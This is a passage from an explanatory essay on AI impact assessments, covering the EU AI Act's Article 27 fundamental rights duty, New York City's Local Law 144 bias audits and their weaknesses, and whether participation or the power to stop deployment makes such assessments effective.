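| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

Systems already in use before the high-risk duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If the invented hospital counts as a public authority and starts using the model this winter, it could go without a fundamental rights assessment until August 2030. A private clinic could go without one indefinitely. The rule avoids reviewing every old system at once, but it gives organisations a reason to start using systems before the deadline.

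Article 27 might also never cover the call list. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, such as healthcare, and systems for emergency triage. A routine follow-up call might fit neither category. If the model were high-risk only because it was a medical device, Article 27 would not apply.

The Omnibus also changed the content of the duty. Originally, the rights assessment had to complement the data protection assessment. Now, where parts of the data protection assessment already meet one of the duties, a deployer may refer to them or copy them into the rights assessment. This saves work, but *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, warns that it could become a shortcut that narrows the rights assessment to data protection.

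Some evidence supports that worry. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, draws on 38 interviews with providers, users and experts in five countries. None of the providers or users assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance and business or legal risks, and some tested for bias. Nobody working on education systems mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. Many relied on human oversight to prevent harm, although the people overseeing a system may trust it too much. The interviews took place before the Article 27 duty applied, so they cannot show whether it will work.

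### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5, far below the 0.8 in the federal guideline on hiring, and still comply.

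For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for these documents for hundreds of hours and found 116 audits, which 31 organisations had posted by November 2024. About 2% of the 500 largest US companies had one, though an industry report found that more than 98% used software to track applicants. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

Missing data makes even the better ratios doubtful, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 60% of the most successful group, which gives a ratio of 0.83. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. If they all belonged to the first group, its selection rate could be between 25% and 75%, and its ratio between 0.42 and 1.25. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants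 had missing data. Assuming the worst about each group in turn, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% if the missing applicants resembled the known ones.

Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes no data on its own applicants. It also allows invented test data when real data are scarce, and at least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Employers sometimes posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, erasing the earlier results.

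The small number of audits does not prove that employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule a human decision. An employer who says that recruiters always have the final word can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and outsiders can't tell whether that employer is exempt or breaking the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

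DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer protection department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of them never reached the department. The department has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it can impose fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

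Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some employers to stop using AI hiring tools altogether, even without enforcement. Nobody has shown that the law made hiring fairer. Whether applicants benefited when employers dropped the tools depends on how those employers chose people instead, which the audits do not cover.

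New York City has had similar trouble examining its own use of AI. A later state audit criticised it for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

### The paperwork objection

Critics argue that impact assessments become paperwork, completed by the party with the most to gain from a favourable answer. The hospital's project team wants its model to go live, and it chooses the test, rates the harms and writes the summary. Gerchick and colleagues describe a related risk called "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or the version of a model that produces the most favourable results. Self-assessment can also determine whether the rules apply at all. Under the AI Act, a provider may decide that a system on the high-risk list does only preparatory work and is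 therefore exempt. When the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights asked people how they would classify their systems, some gave different answers about the same system.

New York required independent audits, the usual safeguard, and still got poor ones. Auditors had trouble obtaining data, and one reported that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic details were missing. Independent audits help only if the auditor can get the records and must apply a standard that the client did not choose.

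Publication helps more, because it let researchers find these faults. It would work better with the changes Gerchick and colleagues recommend: a central public register, a standard format that computers can read, and a ban on overwriting old audits. Checking a published assessment still takes time and skill, and few rejected applicants have either.

Participation brings in people who have nothing to gain from a favourable answer. But Amsterdam's Participation Council told the city to abandon Smart Check more than a year before the live pilot, and the city went ahead. When people can only advise, their presence may make a decision look more legitimate without changing it. The hospital could reduce this risk by replying in writing to each objection and letting the patients publish their own comments beside the assessment.

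The power to stop deployment seems to matter most. Smart Check ended when an official with that power saw the pilot's results. In New York, by contrast, half of the audits contained a warning sign, but the law required no response. The GDPR and Canada's system both give somebody outside the project the power to stop deployment, at least in the most serious cases. Article 27 of the AI Act does not, although market surveillance authorities can act against unlawful systems under other parts of the Act.

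An authority that lacks staff or information can make little use of such a power. The agency found that self-assessment works only alongside independent bodies with enough money and expertise, and some data protection authorities already struggle to carry out their duties. Under the Omnibus, equality bodies and other rights authorities can request an organisation's AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them if necessary. How informative these documents are will depend on the tests behind them. Without the hospital's 20 random calls, which would take the nurses little more than three hours a week, a regulator would have almost no way to find out whom the model had missed.
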